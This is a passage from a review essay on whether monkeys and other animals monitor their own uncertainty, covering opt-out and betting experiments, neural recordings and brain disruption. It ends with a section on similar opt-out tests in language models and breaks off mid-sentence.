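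Goupil and Kouider (2016) tested infants of 12 and 18 months. An infant saw a toy go into one of two boxes, waited while a curtain hid the boxes, and then pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket, so the researchers could measure how long the infant kept trying. This time depended on both the delay and whether the infant had pointed to the correct box. Proust thinks this rules out an explanation based on memory strength, which she says would predict that only the delay matters. But memories can differ in strength after the same delay, for instance because the infant paid more attention on one trial. A stronger memory would make an infant both more likely to point correctly and more willing to keep searching.

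The experiments strongly suggest that children can act on their uncertainty before they can describe it, but don't show what the children's feelings represent.

### The animal's processing or the difficulty of the task

Perner objected that an animal might judge only that a trial is difficult, which is a judgement about the trial. Proust's own examples of epistemic feelings in people include "this is difficult" and "this looks correct", which also seem to be about the task.

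Langland-Hassan finds the same ambiguity in Proust's model of how monitoring works. In the model, one mechanism gathers evidence for two possible answers and chooses between them. A second mechanism adjusts how much evidence the animal requires before it answers, based on its past successes and failures. If the evidence for "dense" exceeds the evidence for "sparse" by 3 units but the second mechanism requires a difference of 5, the monkey opts out. One could say that the monkey wasn't confident enough or that it judged the box too hard to be worth answering, and the mechanism would be the same either way.

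A reader of Proust's blog post raised a similar problem. A parent who checks on a child at night slows down or turns on a light, and the reader asked what evidence could show whether the parent is responding to the poor light or to their own poor vision. Proust replied that the brain must have ways of distinguishing the two, because otherwise it could not determine whether to recalibrate its confidence or conclude that the world had changed. She expects neuroscience to discover how it does this.

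A behavioural experiment might also help. Suppose a monkey is normally right on 80% of tests of its memory for pictures. A correct answer earns a peanut, and declining the test earns a pellet worth 0.6 of a peanut, so the monkey should take the test whenever its chance of being right is above 60%. One day, after a drug that weakens memory, it gets only half of the tests right. If it concludes that those pictures are hard, it should expect to be right 80% of the time with a new set and take the tests. If it detects that its memory has become worse, it should expect about 50% and decline them. To check that the monkey isn't just discouraged by getting less food, the experimenter could reduce its rewards by the same amount in a task that doesn't require memory and see whether it opts out more there too.

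If the monkey opted out more often on memory tests, including those with new pictures, but not on other tests, it would probably be using information about its own memory. A sceptic could still say it had learned that tests after a delay were hard that day. But this explanation would be less plausible if the monkey also opted out more often in unfamiliar kinds of memory task.

Unlike Proust and Perner, Nagel argues that people may be guided by an epistemic feeling only when they take it to be about one of their mental states. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people recalled either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding so many examples had been hard. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people that background music was making recall difficult, so it depended on what people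 thought had caused the difficulty.

Another of Nagel's examples seems to count against this view. Most people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach gave people feedback that easy-to-read statements were false, and they soon began to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. They didn't report any awareness that the colour of the text had affected their judgements. Nagel compares such learning to a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food. The cat can learn this without thinking about its own hearing, and a monkey might similarly learn what slow recall means without thinking about its own memory.

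Proust could accept that the animal detects only difficulty if she adopted Langland-Hassan's suggestion that detecting difficulty is part of how people find out that they don't know something. The suggestion builds on the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea that people can find out whether they believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining. This procedure, called an ascent routine, doesn't explain how people discover that they have no opinion, for example about whether it is raining in San Francisco. Noticing that the question is hard would explain how they do.

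The repair conflicts with Proust's view that procedural and declarative metacognition are distinct capacities that evolved separately. She considers ascent routines too shallow to count as real self-knowledge. Langland-Hassan asks what declarative metacognition lets people do beyond what ascent routines allow, and notes that there seems to be no nonverbal test for it. If the repair is right, people who are good at opting out should also tend to be good at judging their confidence. Nicholson and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two abilities. This fits Proust's view better, but their sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

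### A dilemma for the middle positions

Carruthers and Williams argue that there is little room for a middle position. An animal that monitored its thinking without concepts would still represent that thinking, just as seeing a colour involves representing the colour. Defenders of a middle position must therefore show that animals represent their own thinking or explain why their version of monitoring deserves to be called metacognition.

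Proust denies that epistemic feelings are metarepresentations, but she uses the word more narrowly than Carruthers and Williams do. For her, a metarepresentation refers to the content of another representation, such as the belief that the box is dense. She thinks a feeling reflects only how the processing went, such as how long it took. But the length of a memory search is a fact about the animal's own thinking. If the feeling represents that fact, it should count as a metarepresentation in Carruthers and Williams's sense. If a slow search merely causes the feeling, the feeling may be no more about the mind than hunger is.

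Even some sceptics who doubt that opt-out behaviour shows metacognition now accept that animals may have simple representations of their own cognition. One candidate is a signal of how much mental effort a task requires. Another is the signal produced when an animal searches its memory and finds nothing, if that signal simply means "unknown".

### Reading one's own behaviour

*Submetacognition*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that animals and people track their own behaviour rather than their mental states. It builds on Cecilia Heyes's idea of "submentalising". A low-ranking ape could mislead a dominant one about where the best food is by tracking only where the dominant ape looks, without knowing what it believes. Similarly, a monkey could notice that it is hesitating and opt out. The abstract holds that people, too, work out what they think by observing their own behaviour,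 and that they rarely, and perhaps never, need to represent their own mental states to guide what they do.

Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, explains the earliest experiments in a similar way, but doesn't think this explanation works for later ones, such as those with deferred feedback.

This proposal conflicts with some of the evidence if it is meant as a complete account of opt-outs and bets. Hampton's monkeys chose before the test appeared, so they couldn't have relied on hesitating over it, and Middlebrooks and Sommer found that reaction times didn't explain their monkeys' bets. The abstract refers to "inner observation" of behaviour. If behaviour includes inner events, such as silently rehearsing a movement, these findings are less of a problem. But the proposal is then hard to distinguish from procedural metacognition, which also relies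 on signals from the animal's own activity.

### A single subject and its moral standing

Comstock and Bauer (2018), in *Getting It Together*, accept Carruthers's first-order explanation but think it lacks a condition they call Unity. The beliefs, desires and feelings that explain an opt-out must belong to one animal and be available to it together. If one monkey weakly believes that a box is dense and another weakly believes that it is sparse, neither has a reason to hesitate. Nor does a single monkey that forms the second belief only after losing the first.

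Comstock and Bauer anticipate the objection that Unity is too obvious to mention. They reply that without it, someone could describe three monkeys whose brains are connected by computers as having a fourth mind, made up of beliefs from each. They also argue that a sceptic could explain any behaviour, however slow or thoughtful, by combining mental states that the animal had at different times.

The point about timing is the more useful one because it limits what a first-order explanation can claim. It also applies to Carruthers's later account, in which a monkey imagines its options one after another, because the monkey must remember how the first felt in order to compare it with the second. But Unity doesn't favour the first-order view, since, as Comstock and Bauer say, an animal that thinks about its own thoughts needs Unity too.

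Comstock and Bauer believe that unity also matters morally. In 1989 Carruthers compared animal experience to that of a driver who daydreams on a motorway and later remembers nothing of the road. If all animal experience were unconscious in this way, it might seem to have little moral importance. Comstock and Bauer reply by assuming, for the sake of argument, that integrated information theory is correct. On this theory, a system is more conscious the more information it generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. They argue that monkeys that opt out must integrate many mental states, so they are probably conscious to a relatively high degree and have a higher moral standing than sceptics may allow.

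This argument is weaker than the argument for Unity. Integrated information theory is controversial, and the experiments didn't measure integrated information. An animal could compare two options without integrating much information. The feelings in Carruthers's risk account may be a better reason for moral concern. If a monkey feels bad when it expects to fail, that could matter morally whether or not it represents its own uncertainty.

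### A monkey with a faded memory

The table compares the positions on a case from Hampton's experiment, in which a monkey sees a picture and, after a long delay, declines the memory test before any test images appear. Comstock and Bauer's position isn't in the table because it agrees with the first-order account about what the monkey represents.

| Position | What the monkey represents | What would count against it |
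|---|---|---|
| Metarepresentation | That its memory is weak or missing | When its memory gets worse, it treats only the affected pictures as hard and doesn't adjust to new ones |
| Procedural metacognition | How well its attempt to recall is going, without any concept of memory | Making recall slower without making it less accurate has no effect on how often it declines |
| First-order appraisal | What was on the screen, how hard the test is and whether taking it will bring food | When its memory gets worse, it declines more memory tests of all kinds but not other tests with equally reduced rewards |
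| Submetacognition | Its own behaviour, such as hesitating or looking away | It still declines the right tests when its behaviour gives no clue |

None of these results would be decisive. For example, a monkey could represent a particular memory as weak without noticing a general decline, and slow recall might have no effect because the monkey had already learned that slowness didn't predict failure.

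Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, notes that the presence or absence of a memory may be one of the few things a monkey can monitor during the delay. This makes submetacognition the least convincing explanation of this case, but choosing between the others is harder. The monkeys tended to bet high on pictures that were easy to see, even though they remembered them no better, which fits Proust's emphasis on fluency. But a first-order appraisal could produce the same mistake if the monkey took a vivid picture as a sign that food would come.

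Some of the disagreement is only about how to define metacognition. Comstock prefers to call "implicit metacognition" simply "cognition". Researchers could agree on every signal in the monkey's brain and what it does, and still disagree about whether to call the process metacognition.

Experiments could test whether the monkey relies on its behaviour, the strength of its memory or the ease of recall. They could also test whether it can tell a hard test from a decline in its own memory, and whether the signal that guides its opt-outs also contributes to people's reports of confidence. Hampton suggests testing which kinds of information monkeys can monitor. Monkeys can sometimes indicate where an image appeared while failing to report that there was one. If they also declined tests on these locations that they would have passed, the signal guiding their opt-outs could not simply be the strength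 of the information guiding their answers.

Even with all these results, researchers might disagree about whether a signal that depends on the monkey's memory represents that memory or only the test. The disagreement would be substantive, because the answer depends on what makes something a representation of one thing rather than another.

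## Recording and disrupting the monkey brain

A monkey's bets alone can't show whether it bases them directly on the signal that produced its answer or whether a separate mechanism assesses that signal first. Recording from the brain or disrupting a small part of it can help. In the response-strength model, for example, opt-outs and answers result from the same competition, so it would be hard to damage one without the other. If a monkey bets badly after a disruption but still answers as accurately as before, betting probably involves a further stage of processing. That stage needn't represent the monkey's own mind, since one process can use or direct another without representing it.

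### Choice and confidence in the same neurons

Some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, towards the back of the brain, fire when a monkey plans to look at a particular place. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, recorded from 70 of them while two rhesus monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Only some of the dots moved together, and the percentage that did is called the coherence. The dots vanished after 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, and after a delay the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. On half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay and offered a sure reward, about 80% as large as the reward for a right answer. The monkey couldn't predict when this would happen, so it had to judge the motion every time.

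The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the coherence was low or the dots appeared only briefly. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on trials without the offer, even when the researchers repeated exactly the same dots. In deciding whether to take the sure reward, the monkeys must therefore have used something internal that varied from trial to trial.

The recorded neurons fired strongly when the monkey was going to choose the target in their part of the visual field, and weakly when it was going to choose the opposite one. When the monkey was going to take the sure reward, average firing stayed between these levels, even before the sure target appeared. Firing varied too little from trial to trial for this average to have come from a mixture of strong and weak trials.

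Kiani and Shadlen explain this with a running total of evidence, v, which rises with evidence for rightward motion and falls with evidence for leftward motion. The sign of v determines the choice. The log odds that the motion is rightward are

log [ Σ p(v | right, C) p(C) / Σ p(v | left, C) p(C) ],

where C is the coherence and each sum covers all the coherences in the experiment. These odds depend on time as well as on v, because a total that builds up slowly probably comes from weak motion.

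For example, suppose half of the clouds have strong motion, which adds 3 units of evidence per second on average, and half have weak motion, which adds 0.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit after one second. If the total is +1 after 0.2 seconds, there is a 93% probability that the motion is rightward. If the total is still +1 after 0.8 seconds, the probability is 72%. To get the most reward, the monkey should answer in the first case and take the sure reward in the second.

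All of this is about dots and time, and it looks a lot like response competition. These neurons help to plan eye movements, so intermediate firing may only mean that neither planned movement was strong enough to beat a look at the sure target. Carruthers could accept every step of Kiani and Shadlen's own explanation. According to the University of Washington, where they did the work, they think the parietal cortex probably passes this certainty on to regions that anticipate reward, which then influence whether the monkey takes the sure bet.

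An artificial network can learn a similar arrangement. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network on a task that let it opt out, and the network came to use a single variable for both its decisions and its confidence.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalyzed recordings from two monkeys that had judged moving dots without any opt-out or bet. The recordings covered 54 to 203 parietal neurons at once. They trained a simple decoder to predict whether each choice was correct, using the neurons' firing just before the monkey moved its eyes. Given one correct and one wrong choice, the decoder rated the correct one higher 72% of the time.

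This was a surprise, because when a monkey is about to look at the target in these neurons' part of the visual field, their average firing reaches about the same level regardless of how strong the motion was or how long the decision took. But some neurons fire more when the motion is strong and others when the decision has taken a long time, so together they carry information about both. The decoded confidence also resembled people's reports of confidence in a similar task. For example, it was higher after correct choices and fast choices.

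Zylberberg and Shadlen caution that the monkeys may not use this information, and say they can't separate it from an expectation of reward. Nobody had trained the monkeys to report confidence, yet a researcher could read it from their neurons, so it seems to be a by-product of making a decision. Finding a confidence signal in a monkey's brain is therefore evidence that the monkey monitors its decisions only if disrupting the signal also changes what the monkey does.

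### Answering well but betting badly

In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues gave two macaques a memory test like Baker's, with lists of four pictures, and had them make a high or a low bet after each answer. Brain scans during the memory test showed two areas that were more active before high bets. One, in area 9 near the top of the prefrontal cortex, was active for the first three pictures, and the other, in the supplementary eye field, for the last.

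The researchers then silenced each area with muscimol, the drug that Lak and colleagues had used on rats. Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets match their accuracy less well for the first three pictures, and silencing the supplementary eye field did the same for the last picture. In both cases the monkeys recognised the pictures as well as before. Injections of salt water had no effect.

These results are hard to explain if one signal directly produces both the answer and the bet. They also count somewhat against the risk-appraisal account. If all bets depended on one general estimate of how likely food was, disrupting the mechanism that produces it should have impaired all of them. Instead, the impairment depended on when the monkey had seen the picture. Carruthers could reply that appraising risk requires memory, and that different kinds of memory may feed into the appraisal by different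 routes. The muscimol would then have blocked one route and left the other intact.

In a press release from the University of Tokyo, Miyamoto goes further and describes a circuit "specializing in metamemory for introspection". The experiment supports the existence of a specialised circuit, but it doesn't show that the circuit's activity is about memory. The activity might equally be about the probability that the picture was in the list.

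A later result on ignorance raises the same question. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* reports that silencing area 10, at the very front of the brain, interfered with monkeys' awareness of events they had not experienced but not of events they had. This looks like the loss of a signal for "I don't remember that", though losing a signal for "that is new" would explain the result equally well.

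Magnetic pulses can show when such a signal matters. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, researchers applied single pulses to area 46d, on the side of the prefrontal cortex, in two macaques. The monkeys compared the resolution of pictures and then waited for a reward. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared made waiting time a poorer guide to whether the monkey was right. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the answer had no such effect. Neither pulse changed the monkeys' accuracy or average waiting time.

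The monkeys seem to work out their confidence while they are still judging the pictures, rather than by looking back on a finished answer. After the early pulses, they also began to wait slightly longer when they had answered quickly. The researchers suggest that the monkeys relied on their own speed once the usual signal was gone. But the correlation was only −0.195, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in waiting time, so speed can't have replaced much of the lost signal.

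Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, studied the effects of permanent brain damage. Three monkeys had lesions high on the side of the prefrontal cortex, three had lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex, and seven had none. Each monkey had to remember the position of a red cross. All three groups remembered it about equally well, but the first group scored worse on metacognition in the version of the task that tested fine differences in position.

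That score should be treated with some caution because the monkeys never bet or opted out. Kwok and colleagues counted fast answers as confident and slow ones as unconfident. The lesions may therefore have weakened only the link between speed and accuracy, which most experiments in this field treat as a cue to exclude. The result also leaves open whether monkeys need the orbitofrontal cortex when they bet. Rats seem to need it to turn confidence into a decision about how long to wait for water, but these monkeys had no such decision to make.

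Subias and colleagues think that dissociations like these bear on Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey with part of its prefrontal cortex disrupted can still know the answer but behave as if it didn't. This shows that knowing the answer isn't enough for betting well. But the monkey may have lost a link between the answer and an expectation of food. If a person could still recognise a ripe berry but no longer expected it to taste sweet, we wouldn't say they had lost knowledge of their own mind.

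### A choice between skill and chance

All of these experiments measured confidence in a judgement that the monkey was making or had already made. Miyamoto, D’Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, asked whether monkeys can predict how well they will do before they have any answer. They also set this prediction against a plain gamble. Four macaques went through these steps:

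1. The monkey saw two clouds of dots, one white and one blue, both drifting downwards. It chose one by reaching to the left or right.
2. The chosen cloud moved to the centre of the screen, and its motion turned by 90 degrees, unpredictably to the left or to the right.
3. The monkey reported the new direction.

White clouds had 100 dots and a coherence of 3% to 75%. A right answer always earned juice, so the monkey's chance of juice equaled its chance of being right. Blue clouds had a coherence of 100%, which made the question very easy, but a right answer earned juice only some of the time. The number of dots, from 10 to 90, indicated the percentage chance that a right answer would earn juice.

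If a monkey is right 85% of the time at a certain coherence, it should choose a white cloud of that coherence over a blue one with 70 dots, but not over one with 90.

The 90-degree turn avoids a problem in Foote and Crystal's rat study, where the rats could already have classified the noise when they chose whether to take the test. When the monkey chose, it could see how jumbled the motion was, but there was no left or right to judge yet, so a contest between "left" and "right" can't explain its choice.

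Miyamoto and colleagues analysed the choices with a logistic regression:

log odds of choosing white = α + β₁ × (the monkey's average accuracy at that coherence) + β₂ × (the blue cloud's chance of juice).

A monkey that chooses well should have a positive β₁ and a negative β₂. The monkeys as a group showed this pattern over 48 sessions, as did 23 people who performed a similar task. The people weighted their own accuracy and the odds on the blue cloud about equally, but the monkeys gave less weight to their own accuracy.

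One of the four monkeys had a negative β₁ on average, so if anything it was less inclined to choose white clouds it did well on. When the researchers looked only at coherences of 25% and above, β₁ was positive in all four. They conclude that monkeys can predict their performance about as well as people can, but only when the task is fairly easy.

If β₁ is negative over the whole range but positive over the easier part, the monkey was probably choosing the hardest white clouds too often. It was close to guessing on those clouds, which is where knowing one's limits is most useful. Still, all four monkeys, including this one, chose white more often when it was the better option.

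### "How well will I do?" or "How hard is this?"

The researchers call the white cloud's chance of reward "performance-dependent" and the blue cloud's "environment-dependent", but a monkey doesn't have to make that distinction. There were seven levels of coherence and seven numbers of dots, and over many trials it could have learned how often each kind of cloud led to juice. It could then choose the cloud that led to juice more often, as the behavioural economic model describes, without noticing that its own skill affects its chance of reward.

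Miyamoto and colleagues try to answer this problem by comparing white clouds of the same coherence. On "challenge" trials, the monkey chose white even though the blue cloud offered good odds. On "inevitable" trials, the blue cloud offered poor odds, so white was the obvious choice. All four monkeys were more accurate on challenge trials (p = 0.013 for the group). They argue that a monkey would give up a good blue cloud only if it felt sure of doing well, and that the pattern is "explainable only in terms of trial-by-trial assessment of their own likely performance".

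The analysis rules out the possibility that the monkey only recognises the seven levels of coherence. It is a clever version of the chosen-forced comparison that uses the value of the alternative instead of forced trials. But it has the same limitation, because one cloud can look clearer than another of the same coherence.

Suppose that at one coherence the motion looks clear on half of the trials, perhaps because the monkey is alert, and the monkey gets 90% of these right. On the other half the motion looks muddled, and the monkey gets 60% right. If the blue cloud offers a 30% chance of juice, the monkey should always choose white, and 75% of its choices will be right. If the blue cloud offers 80%, the monkey should choose white only when the motion looks clear, and 90% of those choices will be right. This monkey is 15 percentage points more accurate on challenge trials, even though it has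 judged only how clear the motion looks and how often clear motion leads to juice.

Motivation could also contribute, since a monkey that has just passed up a good offer might try harder. Miyamoto and colleagues checked whether the monkeys did especially well on challenge trials in sessions where they often chose white against the odds, and found no relation (r = 0.10). General eagerness in some sessions is therefore an unlikely explanation, but effort can also change from one trial to the next. Repeating identical dots, as Kiani and Shadlen did, would rule out differences between the clouds, but not differences in alertness or effort.

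Difficulty also plays a part in theories of human metacognition. In *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition*, Kapetaniou, Moisa and colleagues (2025) used brain stimulation and scans to test a two-layer account, in which the frontopolar cortex supports judgements about one's own performance by communicating with regions that encode how difficult a decision is. If people's brains work this way, detecting difficulty would be a stage in judging one's own performance, as Langland-Hassan suggested, and a monkey could detect difficulty without judging its own performance.

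### Two areas, two kinds of uncertainty

Miyamoto and colleagues scanned three of the monkeys during the task. While a monkey was choosing between the clouds, activity in area 45a, low on the side of the prefrontal cortex, rose with the monkey's chance of success on the white cloud. This activity peaked sooner when the monkey went on to choose white. Activity in a neighbouring area, 47/12o, rose with the odds on the blue cloud and reached a higher peak when the monkey chose blue. Once the monkey was judging left or right, its chance of success was tracked by other regions, including the lateral intraparietal area, and no longer by area 45a.

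This differs from the parietal results, where the same neurons carried both the choice and the confidence. The two findings are compatible because a monkey that has already weighed the evidence can reuse that evidence to judge its confidence, while a monkey choosing a future task can't.

The researchers then disrupted each area with focused ultrasound in three monkeys, two of which they had also scanned. Disrupting 47/12o made the monkeys less attentive to the odds on the blue cloud, while disrupting 45a changed how they responded to the white one. Neither disruption made them worse at reporting the direction of motion. The effects of disrupting the two areas were less distinct when the monkeys chose between two blue clouds. Disrupting 47/12o impaired their choices compared with a control, but not significantly more than disrupting 45a did.

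Oddly, disrupting area 45a made β₁ negative, because the monkeys began to avoid the easy white clouds in particular. If they had simply lost their estimate of success, they should have treated all white clouds alike. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that without a reliable estimate the monkeys became averse to the white option, and that this had little effect on the hard clouds because the monkeys were already ambivalent about those. But a monkey that avoids easy clouds more than hard ones must still be able to tell them apart. Area 45a may therefore matter more for turning information about how easy a cloud is into a preference than for detecting how easy it is.

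The researchers also argue that 45a doesn't just encode expected reward, since it didn't respond to the odds on the blue cloud. It didn't just follow raw coherence either, since the monkey's average accuracy at each coherence fitted the activity better. These controls are useful, but average accuracy on a white cloud was also the average reward from it, and the experiment always paired skill with coherence and chance with the number of dots. So 45a could encode learned payoffs specifically for clouds of jumbled motion.

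An experimenter could separate the two by making coherence indicate the odds of a lottery. The monkey would choose between clouds as before, but the cloud would become perfectly coherent before the monkey had to answer, so the monkey's skill would no longer matter. If activity in 45a still followed coherence, it would be tracking the reward to expect from jumbled motion. If it stopped following coherence, it would be tracking something closer to the monkey's own performance, though this could still be the first-order expectation that answering will work.

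In people, the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex seems to handle both kinds of chance. When researchers disrupted it with magnetic stimulation in *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, people chose to attempt decisions that they then got wrong. The cortical area's connections with other regions involved in the task resemble those of the monkeys' two areas combined, but not those of either one alone. Miyamoto and colleagues add that people use a similar mechanism to judge how well someone else will do, if the other person is no more able than they are. People may be using themselves as a model for the other person, but the mechanism could also be estimating how hard a task is for anyone of about that ability. In that case, even the human mechanism would not be specifically about oneself.

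## Opt-out tests in language models and how to read them

When a monkey or a person chooses a task, they may be judging their own ability or only how hard the task is, and the same ambiguity arises when a language model declines a question. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability, so researchers can often see how likely it was to choose each letter in a multiple-choice question.

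### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal tests because models' self-descriptions are poor evidence. Models have learned from human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can describe an inner life convincingly whether or not they have one. Ackerman instead tested whether models could use information about their own states to do well in a game.

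In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The model first sees a record of 50 other questions, which shows its own answers and whether the teammate was right each time. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, while the teammate has a 60% chance on all of them. The team will get 60% right if the model answers everything or passes everything. If the model passes only the questions it would probably get wrong, the team will get 75% right.

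Ackerman tested models released by six companies between early 2024 and August 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used 447 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA. Ackerman also presented each set in the other's format, making four question sets in all.

Every model had already answered all the questions without a teammate. These baseline answers serve as forced trials, showing how the model did on the questions it later passed to the teammate. No such record exists for the jays that lifted the blue cup.

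A model could do fairly well just by skipping questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, depending on the question set, human-rated difficulty or answer type. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The main measure was the partial correlation between answering correctly at baseline and choosing to answer, controlling for these features.

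Many models scored above zero, and newer ones tended to do better, but the highest score on any question set was 0.3. At that level, correctness explains only about 9% of the variation in choices that remains after accounting for surface features. Few models showed the effect on all four sets.

Correctness is a rough guide to confidence, since a model can be unsure and still guess right. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also measured how evenly they were spread over the possible answers, using entropy:

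H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. If four answers have 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.24 bits. On the multiple-choice sets, the partial correlation between baseline entropy and the later choice reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

This is good evidence that the choice depended on something the token probabilities reflect. A model has no access to these probabilities when it chooses, because its last stage of processing produces them, but an earlier signal could influence both the choice and the probabilities.

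The models didn't use this signal very well. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Surface features of the questions often predicted passing just as well as entropy or correctness did, and they sometimes misled the models. Several models were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, for example, although they answered those more accurately than average. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering. This bias could hide an ability to monitor uncertainty, as it could in the rats that never declined a test.

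Ackerman concludes that these models have a limited ability that depends heavily on context. All of them are more than a year old, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Changing an answer that is no longer visible

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell what it would say. The model sees a baseline question again without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It then has to give a different answer.

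Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the message was that the earlier response had been lost. The score is

lift = (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀),

where r is the share of answers the model changes when told it was wrong, and r₀ is the share it changes in the neutral version. A model that changes 60% in the first case and 20% in the second has a lift of 0.5. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

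A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, choosing an implausible answer or making its choices noisier. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy. For example, a model that picked implausible answers wouldn't favour the answer it had ranked second at baseline. On both multiple-choice sets, none of the three strategies could explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

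Ackerman takes this as evidence that these models can anticipate their own answers. But a model could also treat the message as a hint about the question. If the answer that looks best is wrong, the runner-up is a sensible choice, and most models did tend to choose it. This requires assuming that the rejected answer looked best, but a model could assume that about anybody's answer. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling the model that someone else's answer was wrong. If the model then avoided its own earlier answer just as often, it probably wasn't using information about itself.

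### The animal explanations applied to models

The explanations that researchers have proposed for animals' opt-outs have counterparts in language models.

| Explanation in animals | Counterpart in language models | Does the Delegate Game exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned stimulus cues | The model passes questions whose topic, length or wording suggests difficulty | Partly, through controls for the cues that Ackerman measured |
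| Reward history | Earlier training rewarded abstaining on some kinds of question | Partly, since passing is a new response and the game gives no rewards |
| Response competition | The probabilities are spread so evenly over the answers that "pass" beats each one | Not in the main version, but largely in one where the model decides before it answers |
| Risk appraisal | The model estimates what score to expect from answering and from passing | No |

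Stimulus cues are harder to control for in a model than in an animal. Researchers can play a dolphin the same tone many times and study what varies inside it, but a model that always picks its most probable token does nearly the same thing every time it gets the same prompt. They therefore have to compare different questions, whose differences are visible in the text. The text doesn't reveal how well a particular model knows the answer, since one model may know a footballer's birthplace when another equally capable model does not. Another model's accuracy on the same questions would therefore be a useful control.

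A language model gets its reward history mainly from post-training. In this stage, companies train the model further after it has learned to predict text, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that people tend to prefer answers without expressions of uncertainty, so this training may make models less likely to express it. A company could also reward a model for saying "I don't know" to questions about obscure people. The model might then pass such questions in the Delegate Game out of habit, much as a monkey might avoid densities that had led to timeouts.

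Ackerman allows that training may have taught some models which kinds of question they are bad at, but doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models from several companies succeeded and did just as well on obscure facts as on scientific reasoning. The success across companies is weaker evidence than it seems if the companies train their models in similar ways. The equal success on both kinds of question is better evidence, though a habit of declining obscure questions could work for facts too.

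The Delegate Game requires risk appraisal. To play well, a model has to compare its chance of being right with its teammate's. The judgement "answering will probably lose the team a point" is first-order because it is about an action and its payoff. Nearly all the models passed more questions to better teammates, as expected if they were estimating the score.

Changing the payoffs could help to separate risk appraisal from response competition. *MIRROR* (2026), a set of tests for language models, gives 3 points for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one, and gives a sure point for skipping. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns more on average when

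3p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 50%.

If a wrong answer lost the model 5 points, p would have to be above 75%. A model that estimates its score should then skip more questions, while a fixed tendency to skip wouldn't produce this change. But a model that represented its own uncertainty should also skip more, so the change wouldn't distinguish that explanation from risk appraisal.

### Answers and "pass" as rival tokens

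In the multiple-choice versions of the Delegate Game, the model responds with one letter, either an answer from A to D or T to pass the question to the teammate. All five letters are candidates for the same next token.

Suppose that on an easy question the model gives A a raw score of 4 and the other three answers 0, while on a hard question it gives all four answers a score of 1. T always gets 2. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 84% for A and 11% for T on the easy question. On the hard question, T gets 40% and each answer about 15%. The model passes on the hard question even though T's raw score hasn't changed, as in the constant-strength model of the rats. Passing would also correlate closely with entropy, without any monitoring.

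To check whether competition between letters explains the main result, Ackerman used a version in which the model first outputs only its decision to answer or pass, then sees the question again if it decides to answer. The models tested this way generally still passed more often on questions where their baseline entropy was high, but the effect was smaller. Competition between letters may therefore explain part of the main result, but it can't explain all of it. The model could also have weighed up the answers internally before deciding, just as Foote and Crystal's rats could have classified the noise before the levers came out.

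Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also made models choose between answering and abstaining. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. With the fifth option, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

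That is a small gain for so many abstentions. If the option to abstain didn't change GPT-4o's other answers, it would have got about 60% of the skipped questions right. The instructions may partly explain this result, because they encouraged caution and wrongly suggested that some questions might have no correct answer.

Even so, GPT-4o's confidence on the first run, calculated from its token probabilities, was the best predictor of when it abstained. Its effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, how easily relevant information could be retrieved, or any measure of a question's topic or wording. These controls cover more of the text than Ackerman's do, so the result is stronger evidence that models don't just avoid certain subjects.

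Kumaran and colleagues then changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence trials and 25 low-confidence trials and took the difference, v. While the model worked on new questions, they changed its activity r to

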